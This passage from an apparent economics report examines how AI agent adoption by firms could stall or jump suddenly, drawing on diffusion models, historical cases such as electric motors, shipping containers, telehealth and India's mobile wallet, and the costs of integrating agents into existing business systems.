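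A firm may still wait after adoption becomes profitable. In Stokey's model, the fixed cost falls as others adopt, since latecomers can learn from them or hire their staff. A firm adopts now only if a year's gain exceeds what it would save by waiting a year. If the claims firm could gain $110,000 a year but expects integration to become $120,000 cheaper by next year, it will wait even though it meets the adoption condition. If integration costs then fall more slowly, for example because technical progress slows, firms that have been waiting may all adopt at about the same time.

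The Bass model explains the S-curve differently. Bass tested it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) against sales of eleven consumer products, on the assumption that when people first buy a product depends on how many already have. If A is the share that has adopted, then

dA/dt = (1 − A)(a + bA).

Adoption can jump after years of slow growth even if costs and quality stay the same, because people imitate earlier adopters. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the time of fastest adoption as ln(b/a)/(a + b), where a measures adoption that does not depend on earlier adopters and b measures imitation (usually written p and q). If a is 0.01 a year and b is 0.5, about 7% have adopted after three years and 76% after ten, with the fastest growth between seven and eight years.

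The two models imply different indicators. If thresholds drive adoption, costs will fall before adoption rises. If imitation drives it, the useful indicators are how many firms have adopted and whether other firms can see their results. Both processes can operate together, as in Stokey's model, where earlier adopters reduce the cost for later ones.

### What makes adoption jump

So far adoption has been continuous, even when fast. If costs in the bunched industry stopped falling, adoption would stop growing too. A true jump happens when a small change moves a whole industry from low to high adoption.

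The speed of adoption could matter a lot for workers. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts hired hours by 4.6% at once, while the same gain spread over seven years produces a dip of only a quarter of a percent. The sudden drop is larger because existing products need time to expand after they become cheaper to make, and gradual adoption gives them that time.

*Network effects* can produce a jump when an agent is worth more to a firm if other firms use agents too. Suppose a claims firm gains $5 a task by using agents on its own. It gains another $10 if all its trading partners use them, because nobody has to retype documents, and proportionally less if only some do. If the firm needs a gain of $10 a task to adopt, it will adopt once half of its partners have. If every firm faces the same numbers, the industry can settle at no adoption or at full adoption.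 Suppose it has settled at no adoption, and better agents then raise the gain without partners from $5 to $8. The share of partners needed falls from 50% to 20%, but still no firm adopts. A survey of AI use would show no progress, even though far fewer firms would now have to adopt before the rest followed. One large customer that insists on dealing with agents might be enough to start this.

*Imitation of rivals* works in a similar way. In an industry of ten firms, one might adopt regardless of what others do, another once one rival has adopted, another once two have, and so on. All ten will eventually adopt. But if the firm that was waiting for one rival waits for two instead, adoption stops at a single firm, although nine of the ten firms are exactly as before. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, shows the same sensitivity in large populations. When people's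 thresholds are widely spread around 50%, adoption stalls at half the population. When they are bunched around 10%, growth is at first faster than exponential. (The basic Bass model cannot behave like this, and its growth never accelerates once half have adopted.)

*Shared standards* lower the cost of adoption for many firms at once. If every firm builds its own connection between an agent and its accounting software, each pays the full integration cost. With a common interface, a supplier can build the connection once and sell it to everyone. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that ordinary technical progress mostly changes the content of jobs smoothly, while standardised interfaces can cause discrete reorganisation.

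Automation can become worthwhile for much more work when firms share its costs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) studied 420 work tasks that computer vision could help with. If each firm has to pay for its own system, the work worth automating accounts for only about 11% of the pay for those tasks. That share rises sharply if one system serves the whole economy.

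Inputs are *complementary* when each is of little use without the others. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the accounts, authority to make payments and a record that auditors will accept. A firm with only two of these three still has to pay invoices by hand. Adoption data would not show that the firm is one step from using the agent, but a count of its missing inputs would. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar result for tasks that depend on one another: a firm may have to automate several at once, even if AI quality improves smoothly.

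In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) work out how adoption can jump within a single workflow. A worker who gives AI one step has to check the result. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last result, and the AI starts again if any step fails. The expected time is therefore the time for one round of instructions and checking, divided by the chance that every step succeeds.

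In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 6 minutes for a first step that is hard for AI and 8 minutes for a second step that is easy for AI (the minutes are only for illustration). Instructing the AI and checking the second step takes 4 minutes per attempt. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α¹¹, where α is the AI's quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

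- When α is below 0.5, the worker does everything, in 14 minutes.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step. The total time falls gradually to a little over 10 minutes.
- Above about 0.92, the AI does both steps and the worker checks once. The total falls to 4 minutes when the AI is perfectly reliable.

The last 8 points of quality save more time than the 42 points before them. When quality reaches 0.92, the AI's share of the steps also jumps from half to all, although the model has hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues call such quality levels reorganisation thresholds.

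They also looked for signs of this in data on what people use Claude for. The steps AI does are next to each other more often than they would be by chance, and AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. This supports the idea that steps depend on their neighbours. But the data show where AI does the work, not whether firms switched suddenly, so the thresholds have not yet been tested directly.

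Li and colleagues give a reason to expect more gradual change. Making an AI system good at a task may be cheap, but making it nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more. Firms therefore often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, and they expect this to last. Their argument is strongest where a firm has to train a system for its own work. With a general-purpose agent, the developer pays for most of the extra accuracy, and every customer receives it in the same release. Firms would still have to pay for accuracy that depends on their own data and procedures.

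### Why a slow start is a poor guide to timing

Forecasters often fit an S-curve to the data they have and read off when growth will peak and where it will end. The most common choice is the logistic curve, in which adoption y grows at the rate

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y,

where k is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the data.

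Suppose two technologies are each used by 0.5% of firms, and adoption of both roughly doubles every year at first, but the first levels off at 20% of firms and the second at 100%. After two years, 1.9% of firms have adopted the first and 2.0% the second. A random survey of 10,000 firms would have a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, which is larger than that difference. After eight years, adoption is 17% for the first and 56% for the second.

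Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that even perfect early data can fail to reveal where growth will level off. In one family of curves, growth is purely exponential until adoption reaches half the ceiling, so the ceiling can't be estimated before then. They also found that fitted curves tend to put the turning point too close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level. For example, a July 2020 paper that used such methods predicted 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) likewise warns that fits from early data are very uncertain, which is when forecasts would be most useful.

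Better statistical methods can help a little. Langrené and colleagues describe methods that use estimates from similar products, and cite a comparison in which one search algorithm gave unbiased results using only sales from before the peak. These methods still depend on the Bass model being right, and they cannot detect a network effect that has not begun or a standard that nobody has published.

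Early adopters may also differ from everyone else. If start-ups adopt agents first, their behaviour is little help in predicting when banks will finish their security reviews. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population with one small group and one large group. The infection curves were identical for 18 days and then diverged widely, because the large groups differed in immunity and incubation time.

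A flat year or two does not show that adoption is near its ceiling. In one of Young's models, people adopt once they have seen enough evidence that an innovation worked for others. Adoption in that model always slows at first, because the few people who need no evidence adopt early and the rest wait while results accumulate. Growth can then pick up again.

Early data measure the current growth rate fairly well, which is useful for forecasting the next few months. To predict a turning point, forecasters need information from outside the adoption curve, such as how far firms are from breaking even and which inputs they still lack.

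### What the models leave out

Politics inside a firm can delay or block a profitable technology. Langrené and colleagues recount how Tetsuya Mizoguchi, a Toshiba engineer, had to develop the laptop against strong objections from senior managers. An agent that saves money for the whole company may still take away one department's budget, and the head of that department may have a say in whether to buy it. Politics can also lead firms to buy too early, since executives who want to look modern may choose agents that do not meet the adoption condition. A rise in purchases is therefore weak evidence that costs have fallen far enough.

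Habit is another omission. Langrené and colleagues cite the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932, as a better product that failed to spread. It never replaced QWERTY, even after computers eliminated the jams that QWERTY's layout was meant to prevent. The example also involves a shared standard, since a typist who learned Dvorak would still find QWERTY keyboards everywhere else. Staff who know how to handle a claim by hand face a milder version of the choice between a familiar method and a new one.

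The most important omission for timing is probably how long reorganisation takes. Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which jobs and wages are fixed, from a long run in which the firm can redraw them. Their model finds the lowest-cost arrangement in each case but doesn't include the time needed to move from one to the other. A firm has to discover the new arrangement, negotiate it and retrain people while still serving customers. In a study of twelve industrial innovations that Stokey reviews, the time until half of the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, though all twelve innovations eventually reached every firm. Many firms could therefore meet the adoption condition well before they appear in adoption statistics. That interval would give governments some warning, but only if someone is measuring the costs.

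## Past technologies whose adoption delay ended suddenly

New technologies have usually taken decades to spread between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The paper's 2008 draft estimated an average of 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while PCs and the internet took less than 15 years.

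The two economists inferred adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, since use grows steeply just after adoption and flattens later. American steamship tonnage, for example, suggests adoption in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The estimated dates are 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. When one technology was invented ten years after another, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average. That trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

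In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. They report that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their estimates of 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 years for 4G. Those estimates also make recent technology appear to spread faster than it did. The mobile data end in 2023, so a network introduced in 2009 could not show a lag of more than 14 years, and the data count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Some fairly recent inventions spread slowly, such as solar power, with a lag of 56 years, and electric cars, with a lag of 37 years.

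A technology that reaches a country early is not always used heavily there. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones after adopting them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the S-curve disappears once the data include how much each adopter uses a technology. An S-curve may therefore describe how many adopt a technology but not how much they use it.

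A gradual shortening of adoption delays across generations of technology helps little in predicting when a particular delay will end. Individual technologies that people could have used long before they did are a better guide.

### Electric motors in American factories

Factories could buy reliable electric motors of more than one horsepower from 1885, when Frank Sprague introduced them. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity driving American factory machinery. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, puts their share at about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

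A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned metal shafts running the length of each ceiling. Belts connected the machines to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop work in a whole room. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later factories used "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. "Unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor, became the most common method only after the First World War.

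Saving energy was a poor reason to convert. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but the fuel for generating electricity was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs. Unit drive offered much more, because a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and add buildings without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same machinery, floor space and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had chosen to convert, so they are probably high, but even a fraction of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal savings.

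David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start of factory electrification largely to existing factories, which were designed around drive shafts and were unprofitable to replace while still serviceable. Electrification gained momentum after 1914–1917, when the real price of power from regional utilities fell substantially. In the 1920s, good conditions for investment let firms build new plants around unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. Labour had also become expensive after mass immigration from Europe ended. Relative to prices, hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier.

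The motors' share of capacity rose fairly steadily, by at least 20 percentage points, then 28, then 25 in successive decades, but productivity growth jumped. Manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. David and Wright attribute part of this to changes in the labour market, but the timing fits the spread of unit drive much better than the spread of motors. An observer tracking only the share of electric power would have missed the most important change.

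An observer could have tracked the price of purchased electricity and the number of machine tools built to take a motor. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive. Utilities supplied about 36% of factories' motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Some utilities also covered part of the integration cost. From 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

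Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which drive system factories used, but total power capacity per unit of capital was a usable proxy. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Capacity per unit of capital changed little between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36% in the following decade. Tracking it would have confirmed the switch to unit drive while it was happening, but would not have predicted it.

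The earlier signs were little help in predicting the timing. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and one engineer thought even very small machines would soon have their own motors. But in 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses.

### Shipping containers

Shipping containers worked from their first commercial voyages. In April 1956 the American businessman Malcom McLean sent 58 of them from Newark to Houston on the *Ideal-X*. His staff calculated that loading the ship had cost about 16 cents a ton, against $5.83 for loose cargo. Yet container shipping remained mostly an American domestic business for the next ten years. McLean's company used 35-foot boxes, while Matson, a large shipping line in the Pacific, used 24-foot ones, so equipment designed for one company's boxes did not suit the other's.

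In the second half of the 1960s, the International Organization for Standardization settled on common container sizes and fittings, shipping lines started regular container services across the Atlantic, and ports began investing in special cranes and terminals. About 1% of countries had a container port in 1966, and nearly 90% had one by 1983.

Exporters adopted containers more slowly than ports did. *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua, 2014) found that countries adopted containers exceptionally fast but that firms' use of them rose more gradually. An earlier version of the research, *Fixed Costs, Network Effects, and the International Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua, 2012), describes an S-curve for port infrastructure and slower, more linear growth for containerised trade. *Diffusion Cycle of Containerization* dates the acceleration of containerisation to the early 1970s and the container's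 dominance of world trade to the 1990s. By the mid-2000s, containers carried about 70% by volume of general cargo, which excludes oil, grain and ore.

The standards negotiations were public, and shipyards and crane makers had orders well before the equipment entered service. Those orders would have been good early evidence of where exporters could soon use containers. Rua also found that a country's decision to adopt depended on expected future use, the cost of adopting, and trade with the United States, which was the first and largest user. Existing trade patterns could therefore have helped an observer predict which countries would adopt containers next. Freight rates would have been less useful, because there is surprisingly little evidence that containers reduced them significantly, despite the huge savings in loading.

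### American telehealth in spring 2020

Doctors had treated some patients by video for decades before 2020, and smartphones had made it cheap. But Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, generally paid for telehealth only if patients lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic to take the call. According to the US health department, telehealth accounted for 0.1% of primary care visits in traditional Medicare in February 2020.

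In March, as Covid-19 spread, Medicare waived those limits. It began paying for video visits to patients at home anywhere in the country, at the same rates as office visits, and regulators stopped penalising doctors who used everyday video apps in good faith. In April telehealth made up 43.5% of primary care visits. That share was high partly because office visits fell steeply, but the number of patients using telehealth also rose, from about 13,000 a week before the emergency to nearly 1.7 million in the last week of April.

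Much of the increase later reversed, although Congress repeatedly extended the waivers. Nearly half of traditional Medicare's patients used telehealth in the second quarter of 2020, compared with roughly one in eight in late 2023. Mental health care was an exception. Among providers that use Epic's software, telehealth still accounted for 36% of outpatient visits for mental health and addiction in mid-2021, but only about 5% of other outpatient visits. The waivers allowed telehealth to expand when the pandemic made it urgent, but after the urgency passed, it remained common mainly in care where a conversation could replace a physical visit.

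An observer in 2019 could have seen that Medicare's payment rules were holding telehealth back by comparing Medicare with the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals and did not have those rules. The department provided telehealth to more than 900,000 veterans in its 2019 financial year. Traditional Medicare, with several times as many patients, paid for only about 840,000 telehealth visits in 2019. The comparison would have shown that use could rise quickly if the rules changed, but not that they would change in March 2020.

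### Mobile payments in India

By 2016 Indian shopkeepers could accept payments through a free mobile wallet. They needed only a phone and a bank account, both of which were common, and small merchants paid no fees, but use was growing only modestly. On 8 November, without warning, the government announced that the two largest banknotes, which made up 86.4% of the currency in circulation by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. Banks could not replace the notes quickly, and currency in circulation fell by almost half that month. Cash was available again by about February 2017.

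*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) uses records from the largest wallet company. Transactions grew by more than 150% in the first week, then roughly doubled every week for the rest of the first month. Growth slowed in January, when cash began to return, but merchants kept using the wallet.

A national comparison cannot separate the effects of the cash shortage from those of other changes, such as new government policies to promote electronic payments, so Crouzet and colleagues compared districts. New notes reached the public through "currency chests", bank branches that distribute cash for the central bank. Districts where banks with a chest held a smaller share of deposits had a worse shortage. In those districts, the number of merchants using the wallet rose more and stayed higher, and more new merchants kept joining after the shortage ended. A one-off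 set-up cost could explain why existing users stayed, but not why new ones kept joining.

The explanation offered by Crouzet and colleagues is that each merchant gains when others join, for instance because more customers then carry the wallet. In their model, a merchant earns M by taking cash. The wallet earns E + CX, where E is the profit when nobody else uses it, X is the share of merchants who do, and C measures how much the others' use is worth. In one of their illustrations, M is normally 1, E is 0.97 and C is 0.06. A merchant who considers only current profits would then adopt once

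0.97 + 0.06X > 1, or X > 0.5.

Now suppose a cash shortage cuts M to 0.9. The wallet becomes worthwhile even if nobody else uses it, and merchants start to join. If more than half have joined when cash returns, the rest have reason to follow, but if fewer have, merchants start going back to cash. (The full model is more complicated because merchants switch gradually and consider future profits.) This is a version of the network effect behind the jumps described in "Why adoption can jump after years of slow growth".

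Crouzet and colleagues estimated that without these mutual benefits, adoption would have been 45% lower. They found a stronger response in districts closer to cities where the wallet was already popular. Distance from those cities did not predict adoption of mobile phones or online loans, so the pattern probably reflects more than greater enthusiasm for new technology. In their model, a shortage about half as severe that lasted twice as long would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and left smaller differences between regions.

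Debit cards provide a contrast. In a sample of supermarket purchases, *Digital Payments Induce Excessive Spending* found that the use of cash fell from 72% in October 2016 to 52% in November, and that debit cards filled most of the gap. People who already had cards used them more, but the number of cards in issue did not clearly grow faster. Crouzet and colleagues suggest that set-up costs, such as the terminal a shop needs to accept cards, limited the number of new users.

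Before India's demonetization in November 2016, an observer could have counted the merchants using the mobile wallet, the people with phones and bank accounts, and the currency chests in each district. Those figures would have helped predict where adoption would rise most in a cash shortage, but not when a shortage would come. The government kept the date secret, even though this meant it could not print enough new notes beforehand.

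### Electronic records in American hospitals

American researchers built working electronic patient records in the 1970s, and the Department of Veterans Affairs later introduced them across its hospitals. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of giving most Americans an electronic record within ten years. In 2008 only about 9% of non-federal general hospitals had even a basic system.

In February 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act. Under the Act, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, began paying hospitals in 2011 to use certified electronic health records in specified ways. Medicare later cut its payments to hospitals that did not. The incentive payments to hospitals and doctors totalled more than $30 billion. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from 16% in 2010 to 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 84% in 2015.

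Some of that growth might have happened anyway, as software improved and younger doctors arrived. Adler-Milstein and Jha tested this in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017) by comparing hospitals eligible for the payments with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the annual increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The two groups do different work, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is strong evidence that the money caused most of the acceleration.

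The subsidies did more to get hospitals to adopt electronic records than to get them to share those records. In 2015, only about a quarter of hospitals could electronically find, send and receive records and integrate outside records into their own systems, so a hospital with a modern record system could still depend on faxes from a nearby clinic.

This change was the easiest to foresee. The law set out the payments about two years before they began, and annual surveys measured adoption. A forecaster could also have compared the payments with the cost of a new system. The 2004 target would have been a poor indicator because it came with no comparable funding.

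### Walmart's radio tags

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a small chip with an antenna. A reader can identify many tags at once through cardboard, so warehouse staff do not have to scan each barcode. In June 2003 Walmart, the world's largest retailer, told its 100 largest suppliers to put tags on cases and pallets by January 2005. The US Defense Department announced its own requirement for suppliers a few months later. In December 2004 an industry body approved a common standard, and technology companies invested heavily in readers and software.

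A 2005 University of Arkansas study found 16% fewer out-of-stock products in Walmart stores that used radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags. Yet by early 2007 Walmart had equipped only five of its more than 100 distribution centres with RFID. In 2008 Sam's Club, its chain of warehouse stores, announced a $2 charge for each untagged pallet that suppliers sent to one distribution centre. A year later it cut the charge to 12 cents.

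The suppliers had to pay for the tags, while Walmart received most of the benefit. At 15 cents a tag, a supplier shipping 20 million cases a year would have spent $3 million a year on tags, before buying any equipment. Many suppliers attached tags just before delivery and did not use them in their own operations, a practice the industry called "slap and ship". Like the factories that bought motors but kept their shafts, these suppliers had installed the technology without changing how they worked. Metal and liquids also interfered with the signals, which was a problem because Walmart sells so many cans and bottles.

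RFID eventually succeeded in a different use, tagging individual garments. Clothing retailers adopted it because a tag costs little compared with a pair of jeans and shops lose sales when they cannot find the right size. Walmart began tagging some clothes in 2010 and extended its tagging requirements to products such as homeware in 2022. Manufacturers now sell tens of billions of tags a year. The technology spread as the optimists of 2003 predicted, but a decade or more later than they expected.

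An analyst could have measured the problem in advance. Tags cost several times the 5 cents that many in the industry considered necessary for wide use. The analyst could also have asked suppliers whether they used the data themselves. Counting how many suppliers complied would have given a much more optimistic impression.

### Comparing the warning signs

| Technology | Usable from | What changed | Adoption before and after |
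|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1885 | Cheaper utility power, new factories and higher wages | Under 5% of factory drive capacity in 1899; 53% in 1919; 78% in 1929 |
| Containers | 1956 | Common sizes and port investment | About 1% of countries had a container port in 1966; nearly 90% in 1983 |
| Telehealth | Before 2000 | Medicare waivers and a pandemic | 0.1% of Medicare primary care visits in February 2020; 43.5% in April, followed by a large fall |
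| Indian mobile wallet | Before 2016 | Sudden cash shortage | Modest growth before November 2016; transactions up over 150% in one week |
| Hospital records | 1970s | Subsidies, then penalties | 9% of hospitals in 2008; 84% in 2015 |
| RFID on cases and pallets | By 2003 | Walmart's mandate and a common standard | Five of Walmart's 100-plus distribution centres equipped by early 2007 |

All six technologies worked, often for decades, before the events credited with spreading them. A successful demonstration is therefore necessary for adoption but barely helps forecasters predict when adoption will happen.

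The next table compares the other signs. Its classifications are a matter of judgement, especially for electric motors, where conditions changed over 40 years.

| Sign before the expected rise | Motors | Containers | Telehealth | Wallet | Hospital records | RFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common technical standard | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Heavy investment by suppliers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
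| Pressure from a government or large buyer | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other necessary equipment widely in place | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adopters could expect to gain after paying the costs | Yes, in new factories | Yes, on busy routes | Yes, after the waivers | Yes, during the shortage | Yes, with subsidies | No, for many suppliers |

RFID had standards, investment and a powerful buyer, so even together these are not enough. Adopters of the five technologies that spread came to expect a gain for themselves, as the adoption condition requires, but many of Walmart's suppliers did not. Someone monitoring agents should therefore check who pays for the integration and the errors, and who receives the savings, before treating a new standard or a customer's mandate as a sign of rapid adoption. "Software interfaces and payment systems built for agents" covers the standards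 for agents.

Existing equipment seems to have determined how fast adoption could rise. Use of telehealth and the Indian wallet rose sharply within weeks because most people involved already had phones, and the wallet's users also had bank accounts. Ports needed new cranes, and factories often needed new buildings, so those changes took years or decades even after they became profitable. For agents, the equivalent preparation is organizing a firm's data and permissions.

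These speeds leave governments very different amounts of time to respond. Roughly half of American hospitals had a basic electronic record within four years of the HITECH Act. California took about half that time to pass its AI safety law and begin enforcing it, counting from the first bill. Telehealth went from almost nothing to over 40% of primary care visits in less than two months. Only a regulator with existing powers, like the one that introduced stock market circuit breakers in five weeks, could have responded in that time.

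Forecasts of sudden adoption should separate readiness from the trigger. An observer could have measured how ready patients and doctors were for telehealth before 2020, and how ready Indian merchants were for digital payments before November 2016. The triggers, the COVID-19 pandemic and India's withdrawal of its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, came from outside the technology. High readiness would have justified preparing for rapid adoption, but not predicting the year it would begin.

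Most of these technologies did much the same job throughout their spread. A container in 1975 was about as capable as one in 1956, so each additional user helped close the gap between what was possible and what was routine. Agents keep becoming more capable, so even a rise in adoption as sudden as the Indian wallet's might not close the lag.

### The bias in choosing cases by their outcome

This section includes five of these six technologies because their adoption delays ended. They can help explain how a delay can end, but they cannot show how often delays end or how reliable any warning sign is.

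Suppose a sign precedes 90% of sudden rises in adoption, and 10% of working technologies that few people use take off within five years. The chance that a technology with the sign will take off also depends on how often the sign appears in technologies that don't take off, which success stories don't include.

| Share of technologies that stay stalled but show the sign | Chance that a technology with the sign takes off |
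|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the sign has no predictive value, because the chance of success is 10% with or without it. A historian who studied only the successes would miss this, because 90% of them showed the sign in every row.

RFID is only one failure, so it cannot supply the missing number by itself. Other failures might point to different signs. AT&T launched its Picturephone video-calling service in Pittsburgh in 1970 and expected as many as a million sets to be in use by 1980. It never had more than a few hundred subscribers. Calls were expensive, and subscribers had hardly anybody to call. The people who paid for Picturephone were also the ones who benefited from it, so the test that separates RFID from the successes would not have predicted this failure.

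Larger datasets have a similar problem. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and the twelve industrial innovations that Stokey reviews all eventually reached every firm. Averages from these datasets therefore describe how long successful technologies took to spread, and leave out technologies that have been forgotten or are not yet widely adopted.

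The choice of cases can bias the conclusion toward either slow or sudden change. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which supports their expectation of change over decades. Someone who expects a sudden change could choose telehealth. Even within a single case, the conclusion can depend on the measure and end date. Telehealth looks revolutionary if the data end in April 2020, but a modest, specialised success if they end in 2023. Containers spread in under two decades if you count ports, but took about four decades if you count cargo.

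For a fairer test, a researcher could list every technology that had a common standard, a large buyer and low adoption in a given year, then record what happened to each over the next ten years. Old trade magazines and standards bodies' archives would be good sources because they include products that later failed. The researcher would also have to define "taking off" before looking at the results, including whether adoption had to last after a subsidy or an emergency ended.

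## The cost of connecting agents to existing systems

Suppose a manufacturer buys an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent should read each invoice, compare it with the order and the delivery record, enter it in the accounts and query anything that does not match. It may do all this well in a demonstration before the firm signs the contract, but the firm still has to take most of the following steps to make it work on real invoices.

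| Step | Work before launch | Work that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Connect the shared inbox, the ordering system and the warehouse records | Add new sources, such as a subsidiary's inbox |
| Data cleaning | Merge suppliers listed under several names and delete old bank details | Correct new duplicates and errors |
| Identity and permissions | Give the agent its own account, which can enter invoices but not change bank details | Review its access when staff, rules or systems change |
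| Links to old software | Build a connector to an accounting package that other programs cannot operate directly | Repair the connector after software updates |
| Test cases | Collect past invoices with known correct outcomes, including duplicates and frauds | Rerun the tests with each new model and add new failures |
| Procedure | Decide who handles exceptions and who answers for a wrong payment | Revise the rules as the agent takes on more work |
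| Staff training | Teach clerks to resolve exceptions instead of typing in invoices | Train new staff |
| Maintenance | Set up monitoring and support | Watch for faults and pay for support |

Some of the work of connecting an agent is writing down what employees know rather than changing software. An experienced clerk may know that one supplier always bills for pallets and credits them a month later, and the agent will query every such invoice until somebody records that rule. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper about small and medium-sized companies, describes much of their real work as happening between systems, where employees copy data, compare records and trigger approvals. Invoice handling is work of this kind, which makes it attractive to automate but also means that the agent needs access to several systems before it is useful.

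The integration cost covers only the work before launch. Repairs, retesting and access reviews add a recurring cost. If these cost the invented claims firm in "Why adoption can jump after years of slow growth" $40,000 a year, it would have to gain $140,000 a year to meet the adoption condition, rather than $100,000.

A second agent usually costs less to connect. If the manufacturer later buys one to answer suppliers' questions about late payments, it can reuse the cleaned supplier list, the connector and much of the security review. Average integration costs can fall as firms gain experience, even if a first deployment gets no easier.

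### What surveys and studies have found

The best official evidence on barriers comes from a British survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between 7 January and 21 April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that limited skills, expertise or understanding of possible uses was a barrier for 67% of businesses that already used AI and 78% of those planning to. Among businesses that had not adopted AI, 65% cited the lack of a clear business case or a proven return.

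These answers are only weak evidence about the cost of connecting agents. Adopters mostly used simple tools, particularly for generating text, which a firm can use without connecting them to its existing systems. A missing business case might mean that integration would cost too much, or that the owner has never worked it out. The interviews are also fairly old. At METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete roughly quadrupled between the last interview and early December.

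Ingham reports that 65% of businesses using or planning to use AI expected larger AI budgets, which could mean more agents or more expensive projects. An earlier government survey of 20 technologies, *Insights from the UK innovation diffusion and adoption survey*, published in September 2025, found that newer technologies tended to cost more to acquire and integrate, and to take longer to adopt. It grouped AI with the established technologies. That is reasonable for chatbots, but an agent that can change a company's accounts is probably more like the newer ones.

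Poor data quality and organisational silos are probably real barriers to AI adoption. *AI initiatives in UK businesses* (Milburn, 2026) reports that both were among the barriers found in a survey of 500 senior decision-makers in Britain. Snowflake, which sells data platforms, commissioned the survey, and surveys paid for by suppliers often emphasise problems that the supplier can solve. But *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, cites a global survey of financial services that also found poor and fragmented data holding adoption back, along with old infrastructure and a shortage of skilled staff.

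In 2025, MIT's Project NANDA found that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss, based on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. That is a demanding test, because an invoice agent could run every day and save two clerks an hour each without a detectable effect on the company's accounts.

Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, proposes an explanation for such figures. A project has to pass through six stages: choosing a model, integration, governance, redesign of the work, adoption by staff, and measurable value. If 60% of projects survive each stage, only about 5% (0.6⁶) survive all six. Raising survival to 90% at one stage would increase the total only to 7%, whereas raising it to 80% at every stage would increase it to 26%. If this model is right, a better connector alone will not make many more projects succeed.

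But the arithmetic does not show that the model is right, because Costa's survival rates are illustrative and someone free to choose six rates can reproduce almost any total. The stages are also unlikely to be independent, since a firm with tidy records and clear responsibilities probably does well at several of them. Costa works for HCLTech, an IT services company that sells help with deployment. He says the framework best suits medium-sized and large organisations, and that model quality may matter more for very small ones.

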